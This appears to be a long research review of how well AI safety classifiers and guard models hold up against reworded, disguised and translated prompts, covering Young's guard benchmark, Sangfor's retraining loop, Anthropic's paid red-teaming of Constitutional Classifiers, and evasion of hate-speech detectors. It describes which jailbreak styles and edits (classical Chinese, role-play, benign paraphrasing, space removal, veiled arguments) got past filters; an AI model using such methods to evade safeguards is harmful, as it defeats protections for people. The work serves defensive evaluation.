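The closest 2026 experiment on prompts found much smaller effects. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 guards for AI agents, which are chatbots that can take actions such as sending email. Each guard takes the user's instruction and the agent's log as input, then blocks or allows the next action. The researchers reworded 58 instructions in six ways, including a version with typos, a terse one, a polite one and one written by a person, and left everything else unchanged. As a control, they changed only the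 spacing.

The placebo alone changed some verdicts, including 12.7% of one model's. For general-purpose models, rewording raised the flip rate by at most 1.4 percentage points above the placebo. The largest rise for a guard built for agents was 3.5 points. Only one guard lost a measurable amount of recall under any English rewording. Translation had larger effects, and one small model lost 7.4 points of recall when the instruction was in Amharic.

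These rates are for single rewordings, so they look too small when compared directly with Pinneri and Louizos's figures. If each rewording independently had a 1.4% chance of flipping a verdict, at least one of 15 would flip it about 19% of the time. The test was also easy in one respect, because the harm was in the agent's actions, which didn't change, and the reworded instruction was often redundant. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same 3,660 verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the instruction. The experiment shows that rewording the text around the harm rarely changes these guards' verdicts, but it doesn't test rewording of the harmful request itself.

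### New prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on unfamiliar prompts. Of the 1,445 prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Most of the new ones present a request as research, corporate security work or an appeal for sympathy.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that people choosing a guard model should give generalisation more weight than overall accuracy.

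But accuracy combines harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets mix them in very different proportions. According to the paper's totals, the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10. A guard model that flags almost nothing would be right about nearly all the harmless prompts, so its accuracy would be much lower on the new set even if it missed harmful prompts at the same rate on both.

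The published figures allow a fairer comparison. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It labelled 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most 10 of those 49 were harmless. So it flagged 39 to 49 of the new harmful prompts and 718 to 728 of the public ones. The next table applies the same calculation to other models.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall on harmful prompts, public | Recall on harmful prompts, new |
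|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 34% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87% | 42% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 85% | 47% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 58% | 30% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% | 50% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and large for the three most accurate models, but the reported 26-point gap for Llama Guard 3 8B nearly disappears because that model missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets.

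Granite Guardian 3.2's small gap isn't evidence of robustness either. It flagged about half of the harmful prompts in each set, and a classifier that flagged half of all prompts at random would also show a small gap. It also wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless prompts. Young reports that it allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which implies that it gave no usable label for more than a third of them.

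Part of the reason is a failure that Young calls "helpful mode", in which a guard model answers the prompt instead of classifying it. This happened in 11% of responses from Granite Guardian 3.2 and 14% of those from NVIDIA's Nemotron guard model. Guard models built from chatbots can apparently revert to acting like them, so classifiers are not completely immune to a chatbot's tendency to help, although an operator could block any prompt that doesn't get a valid label.

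### What the gap mixes together

Young's comparison between public and new prompts changes at least three things at once. The new prompts use different framings, ask for different things, and can't have been in the training data.

Some of the new prompts are arguably harmless. Young's examples include a bereaved customer who asks for a late refund and a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The second belongs to a group of "boundary cases" that the paper seems to count as harmful, since it reports that the guard models wrongly allowed 88% of them. Young reports that annotators largely agreed on the labels of the new prompts, but people can agree that a request is suspicious even if it falls outside every category a guard model is supposed to flag, as the refund request would under a typical content policy.

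Young's preferred explanation is overfitting to public benchmarks, possibly through contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes test items or close copies of them, so the model's score overstates how well it handles new prompts. Guard model developers often train on public datasets deliberately. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) treats two rival models' scores on the AEGIS, WildGuard and ToxicChat benchmarks as "in-domain" because their training data covered those sets. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports in-domain and out-of-domain scores separately, so readers can see any gap between them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts from real and benchmark-derived prompts and then decontaminates the result.

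None of this shows that Qwen3Guard trained on the prompts in Young's public set, and Young accepts that the gap can't prove it. The paper's error rates suggest that disguise and ambiguity matter more. They cover 105 of the new prompts, all disguised or borderline, on which the guard models were wrong between 77% and 97% of the time, or about 89 errors per model. The nine models with published scores on the new prompts made about 92 errors each. If the error rates cover the same nine, each model made only about 3 errors on the other 40 prompts, which include openly dangerous requests and crude attempts to override a chatbot's instructions.

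The guard models seem to have done well on new prompts that state the harm openly. They should have done badly on these if they had only memorised public prompts. This calculation is only suggestive, because it relies on tables that don't fully agree with each other and the 40 probably include the harmless prompts.

Other evidence also points to wording. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged harmless prompts more often as the number of alarming cue words in them increased. Its keyword-based training prompts might have caused this, and many of Young's new prompts avoid such words. In the same paper, Qwen3Guard still did well on familiar kinds of prompts, with an overall F1 of 82.75 on held-out public datasets, close to the best model's 84.91. Separating the effect of the disguise from that of the content would require testing each request in both plain and disguised form.

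### Why Llama Guard looks so weak here

Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 21.8% of Young's harmful prompts, but it caught 96% of harmful answers in the study by Eiras and colleagues. Llama Guard flagged 96% of direct requests in Xin and colleagues' tests. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), it flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 54% of attacks on AI agents, with false positive rates of about 10% on both.

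The test set probably explains most of the difference. Of Young's 800 harmful public prompts, 700 are jailbreak templates that people shared online. Many templates tell the chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona, and some may contain no specific harmful request. Llama Guard checks text for categories of harm, so it can reasonably label a template "safe" if no harmful request has been added to it. If it flagged nearly all of the 100 plain requests in the public set, as the other studies suggest, it flagged only about one in nine of the templates.

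The format of the prompt might also matter, since guard models are trained on a particular layout and set of instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that changing the instructions to a judge model, without changing the answers it judged, moved one chatbot's measured rate of harmful answers from 13.3% to 37.5%. Young tried seven formats on five guard models, which didn't include Llama Guard 3 8B. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 49% to 69%, but Llama Guard 3 1B's varied by 3 percentage points and Qwen3Guard's by 1.

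Parsing could also have lowered the scores, because Young's program searched each output for a recognisable verdict and seems to have counted outputs without one as errors. The guard models wrongly allowed 87.3% of prompts with a corporate framing, but the total error rate for those prompts was 96.8%. Most of the 9.5-point difference probably came from outputs that the program couldn't interpret. Such outputs are a problem for anyone running the model, but they aren't evidence that the framing led the classifier to judge a harmful prompt safe.

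## Classifiers in live use and under expert attack

In live use, a classifier's operator can retrain it when something gets through, and attackers can study it and adapt. Tests on fixed sets of prompts don't account for either. Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen, has published results for a guard model that screens its customers' traffic, and Anthropic has published results from paying people to try to break its classifiers.

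Before retraining, Sangfor's guard model caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones. A published attack in Classical Chinese was more successful, getting past the model about 40% of the time before retraining and 11% afterwards. Attackers also got some answers past Anthropic's classifiers, though Anthropic thinks many of their successful paraphrases removed much of the harm along with the harmful wording.

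### A guard model on live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that Sangfor trained on about 200,000 records in Chinese and English and put into production on 30 March 2026. From April to June, Sangfor collected threats that the model handled badly, and the paper follows six of them. Three concern new topics in ordinary prose. The other three put familiar harmful requests into classical Chinese, role-play or mathematical notation. Classical Chinese and role-play are rephrasings, but mathematical notation turns a request into equations and is closer to an encoding attack.

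The paper scores classifiers by F1, the measure that combines recall with precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts the classifier flags, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts it flags, and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts it misses. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row, calculated from the sizes of the test sets, shows the score a classifier would get by flagging everything.

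| Guard model | Classical Chinese | Role-play | Mathematical notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, March 2026 | 72.7 | 84.1 | 58.0 |
| Sangfor, after retraining on that style | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 93.4 | 86.3 | 77.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 89.0 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.5 | 68.3 | 52.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 40.0 | 47.9 | 31.5 |
| Flagging every prompt | 69.8 | 79.7 | 62.4 |

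Retraining clearly helped, but the scores from before it are hard to interpret. The March model scored 72.7 on classical Chinese, barely above the 69.8 it would have scored by flagging everything, so the score alone doesn't show whether it was missing attacks or blocking harmless users.

ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 scored so low that, however many harmless prompts they flagged, ShieldGemma must have missed more than half of the harmful prompts in each set, and Llama Guard 3 at least a fifth. Ming and colleagues attribute this partly to language, because both models were built mainly around English and the test prompts are largely Chinese or mixed. They don't say whether they ran Qwen3Guard in strict or loose mode, which can change its F1 by more than 10 points.

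### Role-play set off false alarms

For role-play, the paper reports recall and the false positive rate separately, and retraining mainly improved the false positive rate. Before retraining, the guard model flagged 1,227 of the 1,260 harmful prompts and 430 of the 643 harmless ones. Afterwards, it flagged 1,231 of the harmful prompts and 11 of the harmless ones, which is four fewer misses and 419 fewer false positives.

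The March model seems to have treated role-play itself as a sign of danger. One harmless prompt in the set asks the chatbot to play a Roman fire chief who calls for an orderly evacuation of a bathhouse. When Pinneri and Louizos restyled safe answers, they found a similar tendency in other guard models.

The 67% is probably not the rate for ordinary harmless role-play, though. According to the paper, the test sets consist of harmful prompts that the live model let through, harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged, and some harmless prompts that Sangfor's staff wrote to be difficult. Choosing prompts this way inflates both error rates.

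The account can't be literally true of the role-play set, because a model that had let all the harmful prompts through would have a recall of zero, and the March model's was 97%. A later version was live by the time Sangfor retrained on role-play, but its F1 of 87.3 requires a recall of at least 77%, so most of the harmful prompts can't have been ones it missed. The set still supports the narrower conclusion that the model's problem on these prompts was overblocking.

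Fixing overblocking carelessly can create evasion. Ming and colleagues tried training only on the new examples that the old model got wrong or was unsure about, which for role-play were mostly harmless ones. False positives fell to 3%, but recall fell too, from 97% to 89%. (The paper gives 89.37 for both recall and F1 in that run. The two don't fit the false positive rate, so one is probably a misprint, but recall falls either way.)

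Gambling was the reverse case. The March model caught only 43% of plainly worded prompts that promoted or coached gambling, because its training hadn't covered the topic. These prompts got past the classifier much more easily than prompts that put a familiar harm in a role it hadn't seen.

### Classical Chinese from users and from a search program

Ming and colleagues also tested three published attacks. These sets contain no harmless prompts, so there can be no false positives, and F1 depends on recall $R$ alone. With F1 on a scale of 0 to 1,

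$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}$$

The recall figures in the next table are derived this way. The program CC-BOS searches for classical-Chinese wordings that get past chatbots. DeepInception is the nested-story template that Xin and colleagues also tested, and LogicBreak uses symbolic logic.

| Guard model | CC-BOS | DeepInception | LogicBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sangfor, March 2026 | 60% | 70% | 56% |
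| Sangfor, after all six rounds | 89% | 94% | 86% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 94% | 84% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 66% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55% | 27% | 46% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9% | 13% | 29% |

The classical Chinese results are some of the best available evidence that a rephrasing designed for chatbots can also get past separate classifiers. Qwen3Guard missed 56% of the CC-BOS prompts. On the classical Chinese in Sangfor's own test set, it missed at most 13% of the harmful prompts, judging by its F1 score. The archaic style alone can't explain this gap, because both sets use it.

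One possible reason is that a search program that keeps whatever wording works on a chatbot will tend to favour vaguer and more allusive requests, which may be harder for a classifier too. Another possible reason is that the two sets contain different requests. Ming and colleagues didn't run the plain versions past the classifiers or report how many of the 500 CC-BOS prompts got a harmful answer. Measuring transfer would require both figures.

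Sangfor's production model wasn't unusually weak on CC-BOS. Three other base models that the team trained on the same starting data had recall between 57% and 65% on it. But on the set from live traffic, those three models already had F1 scores of 88 to 90, compared with 72.7 for the production model. Much of Sangfor's 24-point improvement on that set therefore reflects the production model's poor starting point.

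Llama Guard caught 27% of the DeepInception prompts in Ming and colleagues' tests and 87% or more in Xin and colleagues' tests. Ming and colleagues took 529 prompts from the data that DeepInception's creators had released, while Xin and colleagues applied the attack to their own requests. The underlying requests or the version of the template probably matter more than the technique, so results for attacks with the same name may not be comparable.

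### Retraining on each new threat

Sangfor's retraining loop generates examples of a new threat and trains the guard model on them:

1. Staff confirm that the threat is real, describe it, and collect at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours.
2. Large language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new style, they rewrite both harmful and harmless requests in it, across ten categories of harm, so that the guard model can't treat the style as proof of danger.
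3. Other automated checks remove mislabelled or malformed examples. The live guard model then classifies each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the model ever gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easy ones.
4. The system trains a new model from the original base on the examples kept from every round so far.
5. It puts the new model into service if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and no earlier threat has lost more than 5 points. Otherwise, it adds a corrective training stage or generates new data.

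A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's older manual process. But the count starts only when staff begin to confirm the threat. It excludes the time before anyone notices the problem and the release review at the end, so an attacker could have much longer than a day.

The threshold of 95 also makes the final scores look better than those of a random selection of threats would. Ming and colleagues report six of the 14 threats that the loop closed between April and June, and the loop couldn't close a threat that stayed below 95.

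The fifteenth threat was an attack in a language with little training data. The loop failed on it twice and passed it to Sangfor's staff. Ming and colleagues explain that the language models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor. This could also limit defences against other rephrasings, because a developer can only generate training data in a style that some available model writes well. Models probably write role-play easily but find an obscure dialect or trade jargon harder.

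Training the model on one style of rephrasing did little to improve its detection of others. After the round on classical Chinese, F1 on mathematical notation fell from 58.0 to 57.4. Four more rounds, including the one on role-play, raised it only to 68.7, and it reached 97.0 after the team trained the model on mathematical notation. Wei and colleagues' account of uneven safety training would predict this weak transfer between styles. Training generalised better within a style. Recall on CC-BOS prompts rose by 29 points, although the model was not trained on them.

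Two of the paper's authors work at Sangfor, and the first author did the research as an intern there. The company chose the threats, built the main test sets and sells the product. The team has released all nine test sets, which lets others check the scores but not how well the prompts represent Sangfor's traffic.

### Classifiers that go out of date

A classifier that does well at launch may get worse as attackers change their habits. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on the following nine. Their dataset had about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. The detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

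Retraining every week brought the rate back down. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the team added them to its training data and retrained it, with no human labels after the first month. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for a detector that the team never updated. Retraining with correct labels gave the same result to within a tenth of a percentage point.

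This works only if new attacks resemble old ones. If a detector confidently labelled a harmful poem harmless, it would add the poem to its training data as a harmless example. Consistency training has the same weakness. Piet and colleagues recognise that self-labelling would do badly against an entirely new technique. Sangfor has a person confirm each threat before retraining.

The drift in this dataset was also mainly a change in which jailbreak templates were popular over the year, not a change in writing style. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were made by inserting harmful requests into 76 reusable templates that people had posted on one website. The researchers left out jailbreaks written for a single request, which include most poems and stories, and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. The 5.5% therefore shows that training data becomes outdated, but it isn't an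 estimate of how many rephrasings a classifier will miss after nine months.

Piet and colleagues' second method has the same limitation. It takes a prompt that got a harmful answer, replaces the harmful request with ten others, and checks whether the rest of the prompt still works. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, and found some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed. But a ballad about stealing a tiger has no separate template to reuse if the theft runs through every verse.

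### Paying people to break a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which uses one classifier to check the chatbot's input and another to check its output. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and has a language model generate training examples for each kind. Anthropic then varies the examples by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known jailbreaks. These changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so the classifiers see the same request in many forms. In a later experiment, more types of variation generally made the classifiers more robust.

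Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Their goal was to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was built and could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had counted.

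None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none contained more than five answers with the same detail. One report had seemed to succeed completely, but a software fault in the service around the classifiers had let text through after the output classifier correctly flagged it.

The prototype strongly resisted attacks, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any public service. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version aimed at chemical weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase on chemistry questions. It added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot.

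The team tested this version on 5,681 automated attacks that used methods left out of the classifiers' training data. The chatbot alone stopped 14%, and the full system stopped over 95%, so at most about 6% of the attacks that got past the chatbot's refusals also got past the classifiers. The researchers first discarded prompts that couldn't get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, so the remaining attacks had kept enough of their meaning to be dangerous. But the set mixes rewording with ciphers and translation, and the paper doesn't report a miss rate for rewording alone.

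### Paraphrases that had lost the harm

Sharma and colleagues identify two main strategies in the most successful reports. One was "benign paraphrasing", in which participants reworded a harmful question so that it looked innocuous. The other was asking for very long answers, which could score well by covering many topics. The researchers argue that both mostly exploited the scoring, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's would have been.

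Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards, and a comparison across models supports this. On a random sample of the participants' prompts, a model with no refusal training gave answers that counted as harmful 16% of the time, compared with 14% for a model with refusal training. Most of the prompts were therefore failing for reasons unrelated to safety measures.

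Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Of the prompts that got past the chatbot's refusals, roughly one in seven also got past the input classifier, and one in 28 got past both classifiers. People wrote these prompts with the classifiers in mind, so the shares should be higher than for a published collection of poems. But they also come from the prototype that refused 44% of normal traffic, and that strictness lowers them.

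The argument about scoring doesn't explain everything. Sharma and colleagues accept that participants extracted some harmful information, and some reports answered several questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Success varied by question, from four reports for the hardest to over 30 for the easiest. An innocuous-looking paraphrase can evidently extract harmful information for some questions but not others, and telling which requires checking the answer against the original question.

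None of the successful reports included the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on unfiltered chatbots. Attacks that people build against a filtered system can succeed even when attacks carried over from unfiltered chatbots fail. Persuasion, for example, was a carried-over attack that failed against the best filter in McKenzie and colleagues' weapons test.

### Reading the answer together with the question

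Later attacks on Anthropic's system exposed a weakness in classifiers that check only the answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, some attackers got the chatbot to give answers that looked harmless when read without the question, in some cases through figurative language. This fits the earlier prediction about rephrasings that also disguise the answer.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the answer as the chatbot writes it. In the final version, a probe on the chatbot's internal activity checks traffic first, and about 5.5% goes on to a larger exchange classifier. The next table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

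| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The system had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, but one is too few to prove much. If the system were no better than the first one, a result this good would still happen about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce that result about one time in 20. The comparison is also imperfect because the systems protected different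 chatbots, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

The refusal rates show that robust classifiers no longer have to refuse nearly as much traffic as the prototype did. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the newer paper's comparison, so most of that drop came before the new design.

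These disguises can also make the answers less accurate. Under two attacks that hid both the question and the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Those attacks were closer to encodings than to verse, and a plain rewording would probably reduce accuracy less.

On about 7,000 attack exchanges, the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so similar training data doesn't by itself make two detectors miss the same attacks. But the probe detects harm and doesn't decide whether to refuse, so these results don't show that refusals and classifiers fail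 independently.

The count of vulnerabilities leaves out any attack that worked on five questions or fewer, so it excludes a rephrasing that gets only one dangerous answer. It also covers only the people in the paid programme. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute also attacked versions of Anthropic's system, but the paper doesn't report the institute's results separately.

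### What the 2026 safety reports measure

When AI companies release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. The most prominent figures in OpenAI's recent safety documents don't measure classifiers, although they look like evidence about them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards against hacking on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Calculating recall, the share of harmful activity that is blocked, would also require the total amount of harmful activity. If the older safeguards caught more than 10% of it, some of the tenfold increase would have to come from more attacks, a broader definition of harm or more false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that the new measures can interfere with harmless use and lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable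 model.

The card's jailbreak test covers the chatbot without its full set of production safeguards, so it provides no evidence about the classifiers. OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That figure measures effort, and a large search can miss a style that nobody included in it.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets past refusals has fallen from 41% to 8.5%. If classifiers missed the same fraction of the requests that got past each model, the share getting past both refusals and classifiers would also fall by almost four fifths. It might fall by less, because the prompts that get past a stronger chatbot's refusals may be better disguised, as PAIR's prompts for GPT-4o seem to have been.

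Outside testers sometimes work with the classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biological misuse, and OpenAI disabled its biology filters so that the testers could see what the model itself could do. That is sensible for measuring danger, but it can't show how many of the questions the filters would have caught.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests with both jailbreaks from earlier rounds and new automated attacks. Retesting old jailbreaks shows whether earlier fixes still work, while new attacks better show what an attacker who adapts to the safeguards could do. Reporting the classifiers' results separately for each test would show how much of the protection comes from them.

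## Classifiers that moderate user posts and sort cases for human review

Social networks, forums and counselling services also run classifiers on what people write, to detect hate speech, threats or signs of suicide risk. The classifiers either act on a post directly or pass it to a human reviewer. No chatbot answers the post, so the classifier has to judge the text itself.

Rewording also lowers the recall of moderation classifiers. In a 2026 test, classifiers caught an average of 77% of openly hateful posts but only 21% to 44% of versions rewritten as reasonable-sounding arguments, although people considered many of the rewrites no longer hateful. Unusual wording also causes false alarms, which matter more for posts than for jailbreaks because most people who write in a dialect or use slang aren't trying to evade anything.

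### Why attacks on chatbots are only a partial guide

A rephrasing aimed at a chatbot succeeds if the chatbot gives a harmful answer. A hateful post succeeds if its human readers understand it and the classifier doesn't flag it. Transfer, as defined earlier, therefore has no exact meaning here. The closest equivalent is

$$P(M \mid R) - P(M_0)$$

where $R$ is the event that readers still take the reworded post to mean the same thing, and $M$ and $M_0$ are, as before, misses on the reworded and plain versions.

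Different rewrites are useful for posts, because people read them and no chatbot has to answer. A demand about the form of a chatbot's answer has no purpose in a post, but a post can use misspellings and code words that its readers know, even if a chatbot couldn't follow them. It can also leave its hostile conclusion unstated, while a request for weapons instructions has to be specific enough to get a useful answer. And since there is no answer, there is no output classifier to catch what the first check missed.

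The right label can also depend on who is writing, but the classifier usually has only the text. Friends may greet each other with a slur that may be an insult from a stranger.

### Small edits to hate speech

Early research on evasion mostly tested typographical tricks. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) reproduced seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers. The detectors had been trained on tweets or Wikipedia comments, and they worked poorly on each other's data even on unaltered text. One had an F1 score of 83 on its own dataset and between 14 and 44 on the other three.

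The team then applied six automatic edits to the hateful posts. The table shows F1 on hateful posts for two of the detectors before and after the team retrained them on examples with the same kind of edit.

| Edit | Character-based detector | After retraining | Word-based detector | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | | 70 | |
| Typos | 60 | 71 | 40 | 66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 61 | 74 | 19 | 71 |
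| Spaces added inside words | 75 | 71 | 42 | 64 |
| All spaces removed | 54 | 75 | 0 | 2 |
| Common words added at the end | 48 | 68 | 27 | 68 |
| Words typical of harmless posts added | 47 | 67 | 15 | 69 |

The word-based detector looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary, so a post without spaces becomes a single unknown word. The character-based detector reads short runs of letters, and the edits leave most of these unchanged. Because the edits changed only hateful posts, the number of false positives stayed the same, and the whole fall in F1 before retraining comes from lower recall. If the character-based detector started with precision and recall of 75%, an F1 of 48 means its recall fell to just under 40%.

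Removing the spaces from nine insulting sentences and adding the word "love" also lowered their toxicity scores on Google's Perspective API, from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective classed texts scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. It had already improved since a 2017 study, in which another edit lowered the score of one of these sentences to 0.20. The same edit now left it at 0.94.

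These edits leave the original sentence as it was, so none of them is a rephrasing as this report uses the term. The padding results are the most relevant to current classifiers, because Zhou and colleagues found that text placed around a harmful answer can still change Llama Guard 4's label.

### Functional tests and what has improved since

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which kinds of wording a hate speech detector gets wrong. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where each test checks one specific ability. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 short texts. Eighteen tests contain hate expressed in different ways, such as a threat, a question or a misspelled insult. The other 11 contain harmless texts that resemble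 hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from "I hate immigrants".

Five annotators labelled every text, and the team removed those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The tests therefore cover only clear cases and leave out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

The team tested two detectors built on BERT, an earlier type of language model, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. Perspective flagged 98.6% of plain statements of hatred and 99.3% of hateful questions, so changing the grammar made little difference. It flagged only 85% of texts that implied contempt without stating it. Its larger problem was that it also flagged more than half of the harmless texts. SiftNinja was right about 87% of the harmless texts, but mainly because it flagged very little, including only 9% of the hateful texts.

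*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran the same tests on three more recent language models. The next table compares error rates. It gives only an upper limit when a test wasn't among the 13 with the highest error rates for that model.

| Test | BERT detectors | Perspective, 2020 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate with digits for letters | 52–56% | 32% | 6% | 27% | 22% |
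| Hate with spaces added | 56–62% | 26% | 8% | 33% | 25% |
| Implied contempt | 29–39% | 15% | under 6% | 42% | 29% |
| Harmless: negated hate | 87–88% | 96% | 37% | under 23% | 22% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 61–67% | 72% | 71% | under 23% | 48% |
| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 67–73% | 84% | 94% | 77% | 85% |

The language models handle misspellings much better than the BERT detectors did, and are better at recognising that "No Muslim deserves to die" isn't hateful. They are no better with texts that quote a hateful statement to condemn it, and Llama 3 got 94% of these wrong. Llama 3 also missed very little hate, so it may flag text more readily than Mistral. Mistral made fewer mistakes on most of the harmless texts but missed 42% of the implied contempt.

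Good results on these tests are weaker evidence than bad ones. The texts average nine words, and Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness. The tests have also been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on them. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of those languages.

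### Hostility without hostile words

In content moderation, implied hostility is the closest equivalent to a rephrasing that avoids the harmful terms. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. On a dataset of mostly explicit comments, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts and Amazon's service missed 8%. On ToxiGen, which consists mainly of implicit hate written by a language model, Perspective missed 75% and Amazon's service missed 52%.

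The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33%, which is probably a misprint. Half of the texts were hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%. These comparisons use different texts for explicit and implicit hate, so the texts differ in more than wording.

*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of wording. The researchers extracted the hostile position from each of 4,745 hateful posts and had a language model argue for it from a widely shared value and a claim about the targeted group. For example, an argument might combine the idea that crime harms a community with the claim that a particular group increases crime, and leave the reader to conclude that the group should go. They made two further versions of each argument, one that refers to the group in coded terms and one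 that also adds disclaimers and insinuation. The table gives the share of posts that each model labelled as hate.

| Model | Original post | Argument | Coded group | Veiled hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97% | 74% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92% | 70% | 49% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82% | 61% | 37% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71% | 17% | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 58% | 28% | 71% | 42% |
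| Average of 12 models | 77% | 44% | 33% | 21% |
| Valid according to people | | 85% | 76% | 64% |

For the last row, three annotators checked whether a reader could still infer the hostile position from 500 posts of each rewritten type. More than a third of the most veiled type failed the check, and "not hate" may be the right label for those posts. But these failures don't explain most of the drop. Even if every flagged post had passed the check, average recall on the posts that passed would be at most 51%, 43% and 33% for the three types.

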